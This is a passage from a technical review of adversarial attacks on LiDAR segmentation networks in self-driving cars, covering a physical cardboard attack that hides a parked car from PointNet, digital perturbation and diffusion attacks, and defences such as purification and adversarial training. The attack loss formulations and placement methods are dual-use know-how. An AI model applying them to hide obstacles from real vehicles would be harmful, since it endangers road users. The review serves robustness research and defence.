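With white-box access, $F$ is a layer of the attacked network. In the black-box version, the attacker shifts points slightly, observes how the loss changes, and selects the 100 points with the most influence on it. The semantic loss then measures the distance from each of these points to the nearest of the 100 most influential points in a reference scan, and takes the largest of these distances.

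The black-box search has no access to gradients, so it uses an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly combines candidate arrangements and keeps the better ones. Computing the segmentation loss still requires the model's score for each class, so the attacker needs much more access than someone watching the car in traffic would have.

### Locations that work in the street

A cluster is useless if something else hides it from the scanner. The third loss therefore considers the narrow bundle of beams that encloses each cluster $k$:

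$$L_{\text{occ}} = \kappa \sum_k \max\big(\max D_k - \min D_{\text{other},k},\; 0\big).$$

$D_k$ contains the distances from the scanner to the cluster's points, $D_{\text{other},k}$ contains the distances to all other points in the same bundle, and $\kappa$ is a large constant. If the cluster ends 12 metres away and the nearest other point is at 15 metres, the loss is zero. If that point is at 11 metres instead, the cluster may be out of sight and receives a heavy penalty.

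The formula $X \cup A$ adds the object's points to the scan and keeps all the old ones. A real object would block some of the beams that would otherwise reach the surfaces behind it, so the simulated scans contain some points that a real scanner would not record. The difference may be minor because the clusters are small.

The full search uses a weighted sum of the three losses over many scans. To collect these scans, the attacker drives past with a LiDAR similar to the victim's and records the site from the distances and directions from which the victim might approach. One arrangement must work for all the recorded scans. Since the scanner moves between scans, Zhu and colleagues describe each cluster's location relative to a fixed object and convert it to the scanner's coordinates for each scan.

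Two other features make the result less sensitive to the objects' exact shapes and positions. The algorithm gives every cluster a new random shape at each step, so the search favors locations that work for many shapes. It also minimizes both the total loss and its gradient. (Zhu and colleagues presumably mean the gradient's size, since a gradient is a vector.) Where the gradient is small, the loss changes little if an object stands slightly off its computed location.

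### Five networks on recorded scans

Zhu and colleagues first ran the black-box attack on SemanticKITTI. For each goal, they chose 20 scenes of five consecutive scans from a recording they had not used for training, and added five clusters to each. After the search, they replaced the clusters with new random ones at the same locations, repeated this 100 times, and averaged the point success rates.

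| Network | Representation | Vehicle labelled ground | Road labelled vegetation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | Raw points | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| SqueezeSeg | Range view | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Cylinder3D | Cylindrical voxels | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| PointNet++ | Raw points in local groups | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| PointASNL | Raw points with adaptive sampling | 0.62 | 0.58 |

The attack works on quite different designs. PointNet is the easiest to fool, which is consistent with its lack of information about a point's neighbours that could help correct a misleading summary of all the points. PointNet++ adds that information and resists the attack better. Zhu and colleagues attribute PointASNL's resistance to features that combine nearby and distant points, though they did not test this explanation.

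The ranking is only a rough guide. PointNet and PointNet++ used seven merged classes, while the other three networks used their usual data preparation. The study also doesn't report the networks' accuracy on the same scenes without the attack. If a network already labels some car points as ground, those points count towards the attack's success. Out-of-band accuracy is missing too, so it is unclear how much of the street, besides the chosen points, the networks mislabelled because of the clusters.

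In the control test, random placement had only a small effect on the labels. The danger therefore comes from the search, and an ordinary sign or box near a car is unlikely to hide it. Leaving out the semantic loss also weakened the attack, while adding objects strengthened it. The attack hid over half of the car points with two clusters and around 80% with five. The white-box version did only slightly better than the black-box version, so knowing the network's weights gave an attacker little advantage on these scenes.

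Success fell as the same clusters had to work in more consecutive scans. These are the results for PointNet:

| Consecutive scans | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle labelled ground | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Road labelled vegetation | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

At ten scans a second, 30 scans cover three seconds of driving. Zhu and colleagues consider a rate above 50% enough to keep the parked car hidden throughout the approach. That seems optimistic, because if 45% of a car's points are not relabeled as ground, many of them may keep the vehicle label, and a later stage that looks for clusters of vehicle points could still find the car.

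### The drive towards the parked car

The attack looks much stronger in the physical test. Zhu and colleagues parked a black car in a car park, placed three pieces of cardboard at locations found by the black-box search, and drove towards the car from 20 metres away to 5 metres. Across the 70 scans from this drive, PointNet labelled an average of 97.7% of the car's points as ground.

The car was fully hidden in 44 of 47 scans beyond 10 metres, but in only 12 of 23 at closer range. These figures add up to 56 fully hidden scans, but the paper gives the total as 54, with 5 to 10 points still labelled vehicle in each of the other 16. The share of fully hidden scans is therefore 77% or 80%, depending on which total is correct.

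A few leftover points may not reveal the car. Baidu Apollo's LiDAR software, for example, discards foreground clusters with few points. But the car was most often visible at short range. Whether that leaves enough time to stop depends on speed and braking distance.

The same site served for several variations, each with a drive over the same 15 metres.

| Variation | Scans | Point success rate | Fully hidden beyond 10 m |
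|---|---|---|---|
| Cardboard, approach from behind | 70 | 97.7% | 44 of 47 |
| Approaches from different directions | 210 | 96.0% | 133 of 143 |
| Each piece shifted by up to 0.3 m | 69 | 96.0% | 41 of 46 |
| Two traffic signs and a billboard | 65 | 95.8% | 43 of 44 |
| Another car beside the parked one | 76 | 72.3% | Not given |

The first four rows show that the attack still works when the viewpoint, location or shape changes, at least at this site. On SemanticKITTI, moving each cluster by 0.3 metres had a larger effect, lowering the hiding success rate from 0.83 to 0.61.

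The passing car made the biggest difference. Only 72.3% of the parked car's points became ground, though Zhu and colleagues still count the car as hidden. They do not explain the drop. One possibility is that the second car adds evidence of a vehicle to the features that all points share, and the search did not account for this. Since moving traffic is normal on a road, 72.3% may be a better guide than 97.7% to how well the attack works on a busy street.

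Traffic might also explain why the road test went better than the simulation. The scans from SemanticKITTI show real streets, some with several cars, whereas the road test used one parked car at a site the attackers had scanned beforehand. The cardboard may also have blocked some beams that would have reached the car. The study does not distinguish between these explanations.

The 97.7% figure also lacks a baseline for the drive. Zhu and colleagues show that PointNet recognized the parked car from 15 metres away in individual scans before the attack, and the contrast with the scans after it is striking. But they do not give PointNet's accuracy over a whole approach without cardboard, or with cardboard at random locations.

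### Speed

Zhu and colleagues repeated the attack at five speeds from 5 to 25 miles per hour. The success rate for hiding stayed between 96% and 99% and was highest at 25 mph. The small effect of speed is not very surprising, because the network labels each scan separately. A faster car mostly means fewer scans from the same stretch of road. If the scanner turned ten times a second, a drive of 15 metres would give about 67 scans at 5 mph and 13 at 25 mph. The test gives little evidence about driving at 50 mph, where a car would need to recognize an obstacle from much farther away than 20 metres.

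Speed can matter more when software combines scans over time. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used cardboard near a parked car for a different purpose, to make an approaching car predict that the parked car was about to move into its path. Randomly placed cardboard produced a false but harmless prediction. An arrangement found by search made the test car brake suddenly, but posed no threat when the car approached at a higher speed. The prediction depends on where the parked car appeared to be in several earlier scans, and a different speed changes those scans. Lou and colleagues then designed a search that accounts for varying speeds.

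### Road relabelled as vegetation

For the second goal, the reference scans contain a lot of vegetation in front of the scanner, and the search tries to make the network label road points as vegetation. This attack uses objects, unlike those that can mislead a camera-based steering system with paint or patches on the road.

Zhu and colleagues tested the attack on an empty part of a car park with three pieces of cardboard. PointNet labelled the ground correctly before the attack but labelled the area ahead as vegetation afterwards. The success rate was 71% or 72% at each of the five speeds, well below the rate for hiding a car. In simulation, the attack was also weaker than car hiding on all five networks, and it weakened more as the number of scans grew, falling to 0.36 at 30 scans.

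According to Zhu and colleagues, this is likely because most scenes contain far more ground points than vehicle points, so the same few clusters have to change a larger area. The harm from a partial success would depend on its pattern, which the average does not show. A solid strip of false vegetation across the lane could stop a car that treats vegetation as an obstacle, while scattered points might have little effect.

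### From missing points to missing vehicles

Zhu and colleagues also tested two systems that return boxes around objects but contain a segmentation step.

Frustum-PointNet first uses a 2D detector to find an object in a camera image, then selects the LiDAR points that lie in that direction. A network similar to PointNet separates the object's points from the background, and the system estimates a box from the points that remain. Baidu Apollo 3.0 first divides the LiDAR points into a grid seen from above. It computes eight features for each cell and uses a network to find and group the foreground points. It then removes weak groups and fits boxes to the others.

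Because the attacker could see only the final boxes, Zhu and colleagues treated all points inside a box as foreground and all others as background. They then searched for locations that would turn the foreground ahead of the car into background. In tests on ten KITTI scenes with five added clusters, Apollo's model missed 77% of the vehicles and Frustum-PointNet missed 87%.

An attack succeeds here when the system does not detect a vehicle, so these percentages are not comparable with the shares of mislabelled points in the earlier experiments. They are more relevant to driving, because the later stages cannot steer around a vehicle that was not detected. However, the sample is small, and the paper does not report the number of vehicles or the share that each system missed before the attack. Zhu and colleagues trained both models on KITTI, and ran the LiDAR model from Apollo on its own, not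 as part of a working car.

Frustum-PointNet uses a camera to determine where to search for a vehicle, but the bounding box still depends on the LiDAR segmentation. The attack can therefore hide the vehicle even when the camera detects it. In other forms of sensor fusion, a camera can confirm an obstacle independently.

### Voting among models

Besides additional sensors, Zhu and colleagues suggest using several segmentation networks as a defence. A developer would train them with different starting weights and differently altered training data, run all of them on each scan, and give each point the label that most of them predict. Earlier work on classifying single objects found that adversarial point clouds transfer poorly between models, so if an attack makes one network mislabel a point, the majority label can still be correct.

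Zhu and colleagues did not test this. A simple calculation shows how much it depends on poor transfer. Suppose the attack always fools one of three networks at a given point, and fools each of the other two with probability $q$, independently. The wrong label wins if at least one of the two agrees with it, which happens with probability

$$1 - (1-q)^2.$$

The wrong label wins about 10% of the time if $q$ is 5%, and 36% of the time if $q$ is 20%. The networks' errors are also unlikely to be independent, because the networks all learned from much the same scans.

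The transfer results of Xu and colleagues give some reason to doubt the kind of ensemble that Zhu and colleagues propose, which combines copies of one design. Xu and colleagues' degradation attack remained harmful on a second copy of PointNet++, although it changed colours in indoor scans, so the result may not apply to cardboard beside a road. Networks with different designs might produce different labels more often, and if their wrong labels differ, the vote may have no majority.

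An attacker who knows about the vote can also search for locations that fool most of the networks at once. Zhu and colleagues attacked their five networks separately, so their results do not show how hard this would be. Running several networks also takes more computing power or more time, and both are scarce in a moving car.

A more recent defence addresses attackers who prepare for a known ensemble. *Dynamic Defense for Car-Borne LiDAR Vehicle Detection* (2025) describes Hyper3Def, in which one network generates new detection models while the car is running and the system combines their results. The attacker can no longer compute locations for a fixed set of models. Hyper3Def develops the same idea for vehicle detection, which, unlike segmentation, does not label every point.

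### Removing the added points

Another approach is to remove the objects' points before the network processes them. In *Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), including two members of the 2021 team, use a generative model to estimate the surface of a possible hidden vehicle. The software then removes points that are near this surface but not part of it. The method does not require advance knowledge of the number, shape or location of the objects.

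The new defence's main advantage over adversarial training is that the developer does not need to know the attack in advance. Zhang and colleagues consider adversarial training only marginally useful because it prepares a network for attacks the developer already knows. Earlier software that analysed scans while the car was moving could take several seconds per scan, and one method that looked for the "shadows" of hidden obstacles took tens of seconds. The new defence is meant to process scans as fast as the scanner produces them, and Zhang and colleagues report high detection rates with little delay in simulated and physical tests.

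Their detection rate is the share of attacked scans in which the defence finds the hidden vehicle. It does not include scans without an attack, so it does not measure false alarms. These matter because removing points that belong to a real obstacle would be dangerous. The defence was built for object detection, but cleaning the scan first could in principle help a segmentation network too. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026) report a cleaning method that needs little computation and gives protection comparable to the best neural methods, in *Depth Priors-informed Purification Defense for Car-Borne LiDAR Vehicle Detection*.

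### One team's result

Nobody appears to have independently repeated the road test or published a rebuttal. Zhu, Miao and colleagues presented both attacks again in *Demo*, at a 2022 workshop, but they were the same team, used the same type of scanner and gave no new measurements. The study by Lou and colleagues shares two authors with the original and attacks a different part of the software. The recent test suite by Gkillas and colleagues includes segmentation networks, but it changes numbers in the range view instead of placing objects in a scene.

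Physical attacks on LiDAR are difficult to compare. In *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that few studies share their code or set-ups, and that hardware differences make results hard to reproduce. They developed a common framework for attacks on object detection and printed one computed object for a test with a real scanner, but left physical tests out of their standard procedure because of cost and complexity. In *AE-Morpher*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues describe fooling LiDAR detectors in the physical world as still challenging.

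Nobody has repeated the original tests, so their narrow range matters more. All the reported road results come from PointNet, the easiest of the five networks to fool in simulation. The measured approaches to a hidden car covered 15 metres at one site, and the only other hiding scene is a single example. The target was always a parked car, so the tests do not show whether the attack could hide a vehicle that moves relative to the objects. Xu and colleagues noted that the study used only one public outdoor dataset.

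In *UB researchers find vulnerabilities in safety of AI in driverless cars*, an account of the Buffalo group's work since 2021, Kaiser (2024) reports the researchers' view that these controlled experiments do not mean existing autonomous vehicles are unsafe.

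## Untargeted attacks on LiDAR segmentation networks

The roadside attack needed a site survey, a long search and a test car. Most other attacks on LiDAR segmentation only edit stored scans, and they aim to make the network mislabel as many points as possible. In 2023, Mahima and colleagues published what they believe to be the first comprehensive investigation of such attacks, covering six networks and 500 scans from the SemanticKITTI validation set. PointNet and PointNet++ process raw points. MinkUNet, Cylinder3D and PolarNet use voxels, and PolarNet then converts them into a view from above. SPVCNN combines voxels with features of individual points.

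### Moving, adding and removing points

To move points, Mahima and colleagues used FGSM, PGD and a variant of PGD with momentum. The momentum attack follows a running total $g$ of past gradients,

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_P L}{\lVert \nabla_P L \rVert_1},$$

where $P$ is the attacked point cloud and $\mu$ sets how quickly old gradients fade. A single misleading gradient then has less influence on the direction. In the two attacks with repeated steps, the attacker maximizes a loss that includes a penalty for distance:

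$$L = L_{\text{seg}} - \lambda \sum_i \lVert p'_i - p_i \rVert_2^2.$$

Here $p_i$ and $p'_i$ are the original and moved positions of a point. The attack stays within the fixed limit $\varepsilon$ and also avoids large moves that add little error. This was tested with the Chamfer distance, which measures how far the points of each cloud lie from the nearest points of the other. On MinkUNet, the Chamfer distance per point of mIoU lost was 0.282, compared with 0.340 for an ordinary norm-bounded attack.

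The other two attacks rank points by saliency, which is the gradient of the loss with respect to a point's coordinates. The removal attack deletes the most salient points over ten rounds. The injection attack copies the most salient points and then moves the copies with PGD.

The main result for each network is a robustness score, the mIoU after the attack divided by the mIoU before it. A score of 1 means the attack left the mIoU unchanged. The table gives averages over five strengths of each attack.

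| Network | Moving points (PGD) | Adding points | Removing points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 0.717 | 0.538 | 0.658 |
| PointNet++ | 0.764 | 0.867 | 0.787 |
| MinkUNet | 0.633 | 0.906 | 0.853 |
| Cylinder3D | 0.542 | 0.640 | 0.748 |
| PolarNet | 0.671 | 0.782 | 0.699 |
| SPVCNN | 0.689 | 0.884 | 0.846 |

Of the six networks, Cylinder3D loses the most performance when points are moved, and PointNet when they are added or removed. The averages hide some sharp drops. PointNet++ keeps 71% of its mIoU under PGD with $\varepsilon$ = 0.07 but only 48% with $\varepsilon$ = 0.09. If $\varepsilon$ is in metres, like the dataset's coordinates, the larger value lets points move up to 9 centimetres along each axis. FGSM did less damage than PGD on all six networks, but this may be partly because FGSM could only increase coordinates, while PGD could also decrease them.

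The scores are ratios, so they favour networks that performed poorly before the attack. A network whose mIoU falls from 20% to 18% scores 0.9, while one whose mIoU falls from 60% to 24% scores 0.4, even though the second labels the street better after the attack.

### Scoring points that no longer exist

Attacks that remove points need to be scored differently, because IoU is usually calculated only from the points that remain in the scan. In the earlier example, a network labels 900 of 1,000 car points correctly, misses the other 100, and wrongly labels 50 other points as car, so the IoU for cars is 85.7%. Suppose an attacker deletes one car with 300 points, 270 of which the network had labelled correctly. The IoU is then 630 / (630 + 50 + 70), or 84.0%, a drop of only 1.7 percentage points even though a whole car is missing from the scan.

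Mahima and colleagues therefore put the deleted points back before scoring and give them a label that matches no class, so each counts as a missed point of its true class. In the example, the IoU becomes 630 / (630 + 50 + 370), or 60.0%, which much better reflects the information the planner has lost.

The choice of score changes the result for PointNet++, MinkUNet, Cylinder3D and SPVCNN. Under the usual calculation, their robustness scores were about 1.0, so they labelled the remaining points as well as before. All the damage in the removal column for these networks comes from the missing points. The column therefore reflects how much information the car loses and is a poor measure of how easily the network makes mistakes.

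The corrected score also depends on which classes the attacker deletes points from. If an attack removed 9% of each class's points, the corrected score would be at least 0.91. The four networks scored between 0.663 and 0.801 at that setting, which suggests that the deletions fell disproportionately on small classes, where a few points make a large difference to the IoU. The class results are consistent with this, since the drop in IoU under removal and injection shrank almost in proportion as classes grew. The corrected score would matter just as much for attacks that stop a real sensor from recording a car's points.

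For injection, they made the opposite correction and left the added points out of the score, so it counts only damage to points in the original scan. Adding points changed the labels of existing ones, the same effect that let cardboard beside a car change the car's labels.

### Ground points

Mahima and colleagues compared the drop in IoU for 15 of the 19 classes with each class's share of the points, and found that moving points lowers IoU most for the common classes, especially road, sidewalk and terrain. This may be because the loss adds up errors over all points, so the largest classes dominate the gradient. It may also be because these surfaces are nearly flat and often differ by only a kerb's height, so shifts of a few centimetres can blur the boundary between them.

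An attack that makes a network confuse road with sidewalk may cause a car to steer badly, but it doesn't hide a vehicle. Mahima and colleagues plot their class results without giving a numerical IoU for vehicles, and they don't report which labels the misclassified points received. They conclude that an attacker may need a targeted attack to make a network miss vehicles. Their results can therefore be used to rank networks by overall damage, but they don't measure how well any network would resist an attack that hides vehicles.

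### Why PointNet looks strong in one test and weak in another

In the transfer tests, Mahima and colleagues altered scans using one network's gradients, then ran the other five networks on the altered scans. The table shows the robustness scores under PGD with $\varepsilon$ = 0.09.

| Network under test | Scans prepared on that network | Scans prepared on the others |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 0.600 | 0.920 to 0.956 |
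| PointNet++ | 0.477 | 0.924 to 0.977 |
| MinkUNet | 0.398 | 0.251 to 0.485 |
| Cylinder3D | 0.292 | 0.295 to 0.502 |
| PolarNet | 0.454 | 0.408 to 0.834 |
| SPVCNN | 0.440 | 0.254 to 0.618 |

Adversarial scans made using other networks barely affect the two point-based networks. This seems to conflict with the roadside experiment, in which PointNet was the easiest of five networks to fool.

The roadside search queried the network it was attacking, so its attack did not have to transfer from another network. When Mahima and colleagues attacked PointNet directly, moving points reduced its mIoU by 40% and adding points reduced it by 60% at the largest displacement. The same injection attack reduced PointNet++'s mIoU by only 19%. The roadside attack also adds points, and PointNet is especially sensitive to added points because of its shared summary.

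Injection attacks designed for other networks did little or no harm to PointNet. Its scores under these attacks ranged from 0.979 to 1.152, so it did better on some of the altered scans than on clean ones. A network can be very sensitive to added points and still be largely unaffected by points chosen to attack a different network.

Mahima and colleagues attribute the resistance to moved points to the code they used for PointNet and PointNet++, which rescales coordinates before they reach the network and so shrinks the effect of a small shift. If they are right, the resistance comes from the data preparation as much as from the networks.

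Rescaling might also explain an odd pattern in the other rows. MinkUNet kept 39.8% of its mIoU when the attack used its own gradients but only 25.1% when the attack used scans generated with PointNet. An attacker who knows MinkUNet's weights could also use the PointNet scans, so the direct attack was not the worst case. Mahima and colleagues suggest that researchers use PointNet and PointNet++ as substitutes for networks they cannot access. However, if the limit $\varepsilon$ applied to rescaled coordinates in those two networks, the same value of $\varepsilon$ would let points move farther in metres, and the scans would do more damage simply because they were more distorted.

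### Attacking the range image directly

Mahima and colleagues did not test range-view networks. Two years later, Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues (2025), whose group went on to build LiDAR-SHIELD, did so in *Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation*. They attacked LENet, a small range-view network, in two ways. Moving points in 3D and then projecting the cloud onto a range image lowered the mean IoU from 0.527 to 0.444. Changing the distances in the range image directly lowered it to 0.365, nearly twice as large a drop.

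Projecting the point cloud onto a range image discards much of a 3D attack. In a range image with 1,800 columns, each column covers 7 centimetres at a distance of 20 metres. A point that moves 3 centimetres sideways often stays in the same column, and its distance from the sensor hardly changes, so the network receives almost the same value. If the point does cross into the next column, it may land on a pixel that already holds a nearer point and be discarded. An attack on the range image itself avoids both losses because every change reaches the network.

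The attacker adds a perturbation $\Delta$ to the clean range image $Y$ and solves

$$\min_{\Delta}\; -L_{\text{seg}}(Y + \Delta, Z) + \lambda \lVert \Delta \rVert_F^2,$$

where $Z$ contains the true labels and the size of $\Delta$ may not exceed $\varepsilon$. The solution method is PGD, as before. The comparison between the two attacks is less exact than it looks, because the study does not state the limit on the 3D attack, and part of the gap could come from unequal limits.

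Changing only distances is physically realistic in one respect, because each point stays on the beam that recorded it. But the attack sets tens of thousands of distances independently, which no object in the street could do.

### A network that cleans the scan

The same study proposes a defence, a small network that cleans the range image before LENet processes it. Gkillas and colleagues call it DU-AP, for deep unrolled adversarial purification. It starts from an optimization problem. Given the attacked image $Y_n$, the defender looks for a cleaned image $Y_r$ that minimizes

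$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert Y_n - Y_r \rVert_F^2 + \lambda R(Y_r) + \mu \lVert \nabla_h Y_r \rVert_F^2.$$

The first term keeps the cleaned image close to the sensor's output. The function $R$, which the network learns from data, measures how much the cleaned image differs from a normal range image. The last term penalizes abrupt changes between horizontally neighbouring pixels, since adjacent beams usually hit the same surface.

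To solve the problem, the method keeps a second image $B$, which a small convolutional network $G$ has denoised, and alternates between two steps:

$$Y^{k+1} = Y^{k} + \eta\Big[(Y_n - Y^{k}) + b\,(B^{k} - Y^{k}) - \mu \nabla_h^{\top}\nabla_h Y^{k}\Big], \qquad B^{k+1} = G(Y^{k+1}).$$

(The paper prints the term in $B$ with a different sign, but the form here follows from the paper's objective.) Suppose a pixel's measured value is 12.5 metres, its denoised value is 12.0 metres, $b$ = 1 and $\eta$ = 0.5. Ignoring the smoothness term, the first step moves the pixel to 12.25 metres. In the next round, the first term pulls it back towards 12.5, so the network cannot move it far from the measured value.

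Gkillas and colleagues repeat the two steps five times, whereas an ordinary solver would continue until the image stopped changing. They train the whole sequence as one network, a technique known as deep unrolling. Their network, DU-AP, has about 50,000 parameters, compared with 4 million in LENet and 5 million in ATOP, the generative cleaning method they compare it with.

They state that DU-AP consistently restores over 60% of the lost IoU. The share restored is

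$$\frac{\text{IoU}_{\text{purified}} - \text{IoU}_{\text{attacked}}}{\text{IoU}_{\text{clean}} - \text{IoU}_{\text{attacked}}}.$$

On SemanticPOSS, a dataset from a university campus, the attack at the middle of three strengths lowers the mean IoU from 0.527 to 0.365. DU-AP raises it back to 0.460, recovering 59% of the loss.

| Share of lost IoU restored | Weakest attack | Middle | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
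| SemanticKITTI | 74% | 70% | 69% |
| SemanticPOSS | 57% | 59% | 58% |
| Demonstration vehicle | 18% | 12% | 11% |

The claim holds on SemanticKITTI and narrowly fails on SemanticPOSS. The third row, which covers a real drive, is more concerning. Gkillas and colleagues installed the system on a vehicle with a 16-beam LiDAR and an embedded computer, and recorded a 20-minute drive through a city. They had no hand-made labels, so they treated LENet's output on the clean scans as correct, which makes the clean score 1 by definition. The weakest attack cut the score to 0.437, and DU-AP raised it only to 0.541. DU-AP still did better than the other two defences, and the attacks were digital edits like those on the public datasets. But LENet was trained on data from a different, 64-beam sensor, and DU-AP recovered far less under these conditions than on the public datasets.

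In all of these tests, the attacker computed the perturbation for LENet without the cleaning network in front of it. DU-AP is differentiable, so an attacker with white-box access could compute gradients through both networks and look for changes that survive the cleaning. The study does not test this attack. It also does not report the IoU for unattacked scans passed through DU-AP, which would show whether the cleaning erases small objects from them.

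### What happened to the cars

Unlike most work on degradation attacks, the purification study lists the IoU for every class. These are some of the results on SemanticPOSS at the middle strength.

| | Mean | Car | Person | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.527 | 0.787 | 0.765 | 0.812 |
| Attack, no defence | 0.365 | 0.417 | 0.671 | 0.748 |
| Attack and DU-AP | 0.460 | 0.547 | 0.743 | 0.791 |
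| Attack and adversarial training | 0.431 | 0.671 | 0.698 | 0.793 |
| Attack and ATOP | 0.445 | 0.528 | 0.698 | 0.790 |

The score for cars fell by 0.370, more than for any other class except trash. DU-AP had the best mean score of the defences but restored only 35% of the loss for cars, while adversarial training restored 69%.

The ground class lost only 0.064, which seems to contradict Mahima and colleagues. One possible reason is that SemanticPOSS has a single class for all ground, so the network cannot confuse road with sidewalk. Much of the damage to ground in SemanticKITTI may have been confusion between kinds of ground, although the networks and attacks also differ.

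These numbers are more relevant to hiding cars than an average over classes is. SemanticPOSS also has no truck class, so the network could not have labeled a missed car point as another large vehicle. But the car IoU falls both when the network misses car points and when it labels other points as car, and the study doesn't separate the two errors. It also doesn't report how many cars lost enough points to go undetected, or whether the network labeled the missed points as ground.

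### Training on attacked scans

Adversarial training changes the segmentation network itself. In the standard form, which Mądry and colleagues set out for images, the developer chooses the weights $\theta$ to solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big)\Big].$$

For each training example, an attack searches for the permitted change $\delta$ that causes the largest error, and the training step then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. This multiplies the computation needed for training but doesn't increase the time the trained network takes to process a scan.

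The adversarial training in the table follows a simpler method by Zhou, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Improving the Anti-attack Capability of the RangeNet++*. They do not search for the worst change. For each pixel $p_i$ in the range image, they take the average difference from its eight neighbours and add a fraction $\alpha$ of it:

$$p'_i = p_i + \frac{\alpha}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8}(p_j - p_i).$$

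If $\alpha$ is 0.5, a pixel at 10 metres on the edge of a car moves to 12 metres when its neighbours average 14 metres. This blurs the outlines of objects. The calculation uses neither the network nor the labels, so developers can produce such examples quickly and use them with any range-view network.

On SemanticKITTI, blurring lowered the original RangeNet++'s IoU for cars from 80.2% to 60.1%. When Zhou and colleagues gave the network extra inputs that describe the local shape of the surface, its IoU for cars under attack rose to 67.1%. Training on blurred scans as well raised it to 79.8%, almost the same as without an attack.

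This apparently complete defence was tested on the same kind of blur used in training, so the result shows only that RangeNet++ can learn to cope with one known distortion. The PGD attack in the purification study is a harder test because the defence had not been prepared for it. Under that attack, the IoU for cars recovered to 0.671, still well short of 0.787. On the demonstration vehicle, adversarial training restored only about 4 to 5% of the lost IoU. Gkillas and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on labelled training data that resemble the scenes in which the car will drive.

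Training on adversarial examples can also make a network better at recognizing unusual vehicles. In *3D Adversarial Augmentations for Robust Out-of-Domain Predictions*, Lehner, Gasperini and colleagues (2023) deform the objects in SemanticKITTI scans and retrain Cylinder3D on the result. They learn one small set of deformations for the whole dataset. They move points only along the sensor's beams and keep surfaces smooth, which rules out many shapes that a LiDAR could never record. Some of the deformations push an object towards a chosen wrong class, as a hiding attack does. In one scene from another dataset, Cylinder3D without this training failed to segment three large vehicles, including a pickup truck on tow, and the retrained version did better. Lehner and colleagues designed the method for rare and damaged cars, not for attacks, but similar deformations could be useful in training networks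 to resist hiding attacks.

### Scans that a generative model invents

Bouras and colleagues published their attack with artificial scans in July 2026. It uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into a realistic image by removing the noise in small steps. The model takes a map of labels from SemanticKITTI and produces a range image to match, in 50 steps. For the first half of the process they let the model work normally, so that it can lay out the scene. After that, they add a push to each step:

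$$z_{t-1} = \hat{z}_{t-1} + s\,\frac{\nabla_z L_{\text{seg}}}{\lVert \nabla_z L_{\text{seg}} \rVert_2}.$$

Here $\hat{z}_{t-1}$ is the model's normal result in a compressed form of the range image, and the gradient is the direction that most increases the error of CENet, a segmentation network. The strength $s$ was 3, 6 or 10. Each attacked scan has a clean counterpart made from the same noise and label map, so the push accounts for the whole difference between the two.

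One study compared 1,024 generated scans with versions altered by FGSM and SegPGD. It measured realism with FRID, a distance between the features a neural network extracts from generated scans and those it extracts from real ones. Lower values mean the features are more similar. The study did not use the second network, RangeNet++, to make the attacks.

| Attack | mIoU lost, CENet | mIoU lost, RangeNet++ | FRID | Car IoU, CENet | Car IoU, RangeNet++ |
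|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 106.9 | 42.06% | 68.52% |
| Diffusion, $s$ = 3 | 25.7% | 18.7% | 98.6 | 19.51% | 51.31% |
| Diffusion, $s$ = 6 | 46.8% | 40.1% | 108.6 | 5.83% | 31.32% |
| Diffusion, $s$ = 10 | 64.2% | 58.4% | 136.1 | 1.20% | 16.59% |
| FGSM, $\varepsilon$ = 0.016 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 109.8 | 4.65% | 53.16% |
| SegPGD, $\varepsilon$ = 0.016 | 91.6% | 60.0% | 107.8 | 0.01% | 57.98% |

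Bouras and colleagues argue that their attack transfers better than the older SegPGD at similar realism. They base this on SegPGD's smallest setting, which reduced the mIoU of RangeNet++ by only 21.7%. At the next setting, shown in the table, SegPGD reduced the mIoU of both networks more than any of the diffusion attacks did, and its FRID was close to that of clean scans.

For cars alone, however, the diffusion attack transferred much better than either of the others at a similar FRID. As the last column shows, SegPGD left RangeNet++ with a car IoU of 57.98%, while the diffusion attack with $s$ = 6 cut it to 31.32%.

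This could also happen because the push deforms cars until they no longer resemble cars. Any network would then fail to label them as cars, and arguably should, but the score would still count an error because it assumes that the generated scan shows a car wherever the label map has one. The push does change shapes, and with $s$ = 6 the Chamfer distance from the clean version was over five times as large as for SegPGD. Bouras and colleagues do not report checking whether people would still recognize the cars.

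CENet's mIoU on the clean generated scans was only 9.19%, compared with 61.7% on real scans in the LiDAR-SHIELD tests. The study reports vehicle IoU only for untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong label, and its single targeted example relabels road as sidewalk. It shows that untargeted attacks can nearly erase the car class, but not which labels the planner would receive instead. Because the method generates whole scenes, it is better suited to producing difficult test cases than to attacking a car in traffic.

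### LiDAR-SHIELD and the worst case

Each of these studies used its own networks, settings and code, so their results are hard to compare. Gkillas and colleagues built LiDAR-SHIELD to make such tests easier to repeat. The network under test runs in its own software environment, and a web interface returns a description of the network, its predictions for a scan, or the gradient of the loss on request. A separate program runs the attacks without the network's code, and a small adapter converts each dataset.

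In tests, PGD with an ℓ2 limit of 6 lowered mIoU by similar amounts on three range-view networks: from 64.7% to 46.9% on LENet, from 61.7% to 44.3% on CENet, and from 60.8% to 44.1% on FIDNet. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, which caps the change at each pixel separately, PGD lowered LENet's mIoU to 38.3%.

The black-box attack, Square Attack, did far more damage. It tries random changes to square regions of the image and keeps those that increase the error. With the same cap of 0.3 and 1,000 queries, it reduced LENet to 19.5%. An attacker with full access could also run Square Attack, so the PGD result cannot be an upper bound on the risk here, although Gkillas and colleagues describe white-box attacks as one.

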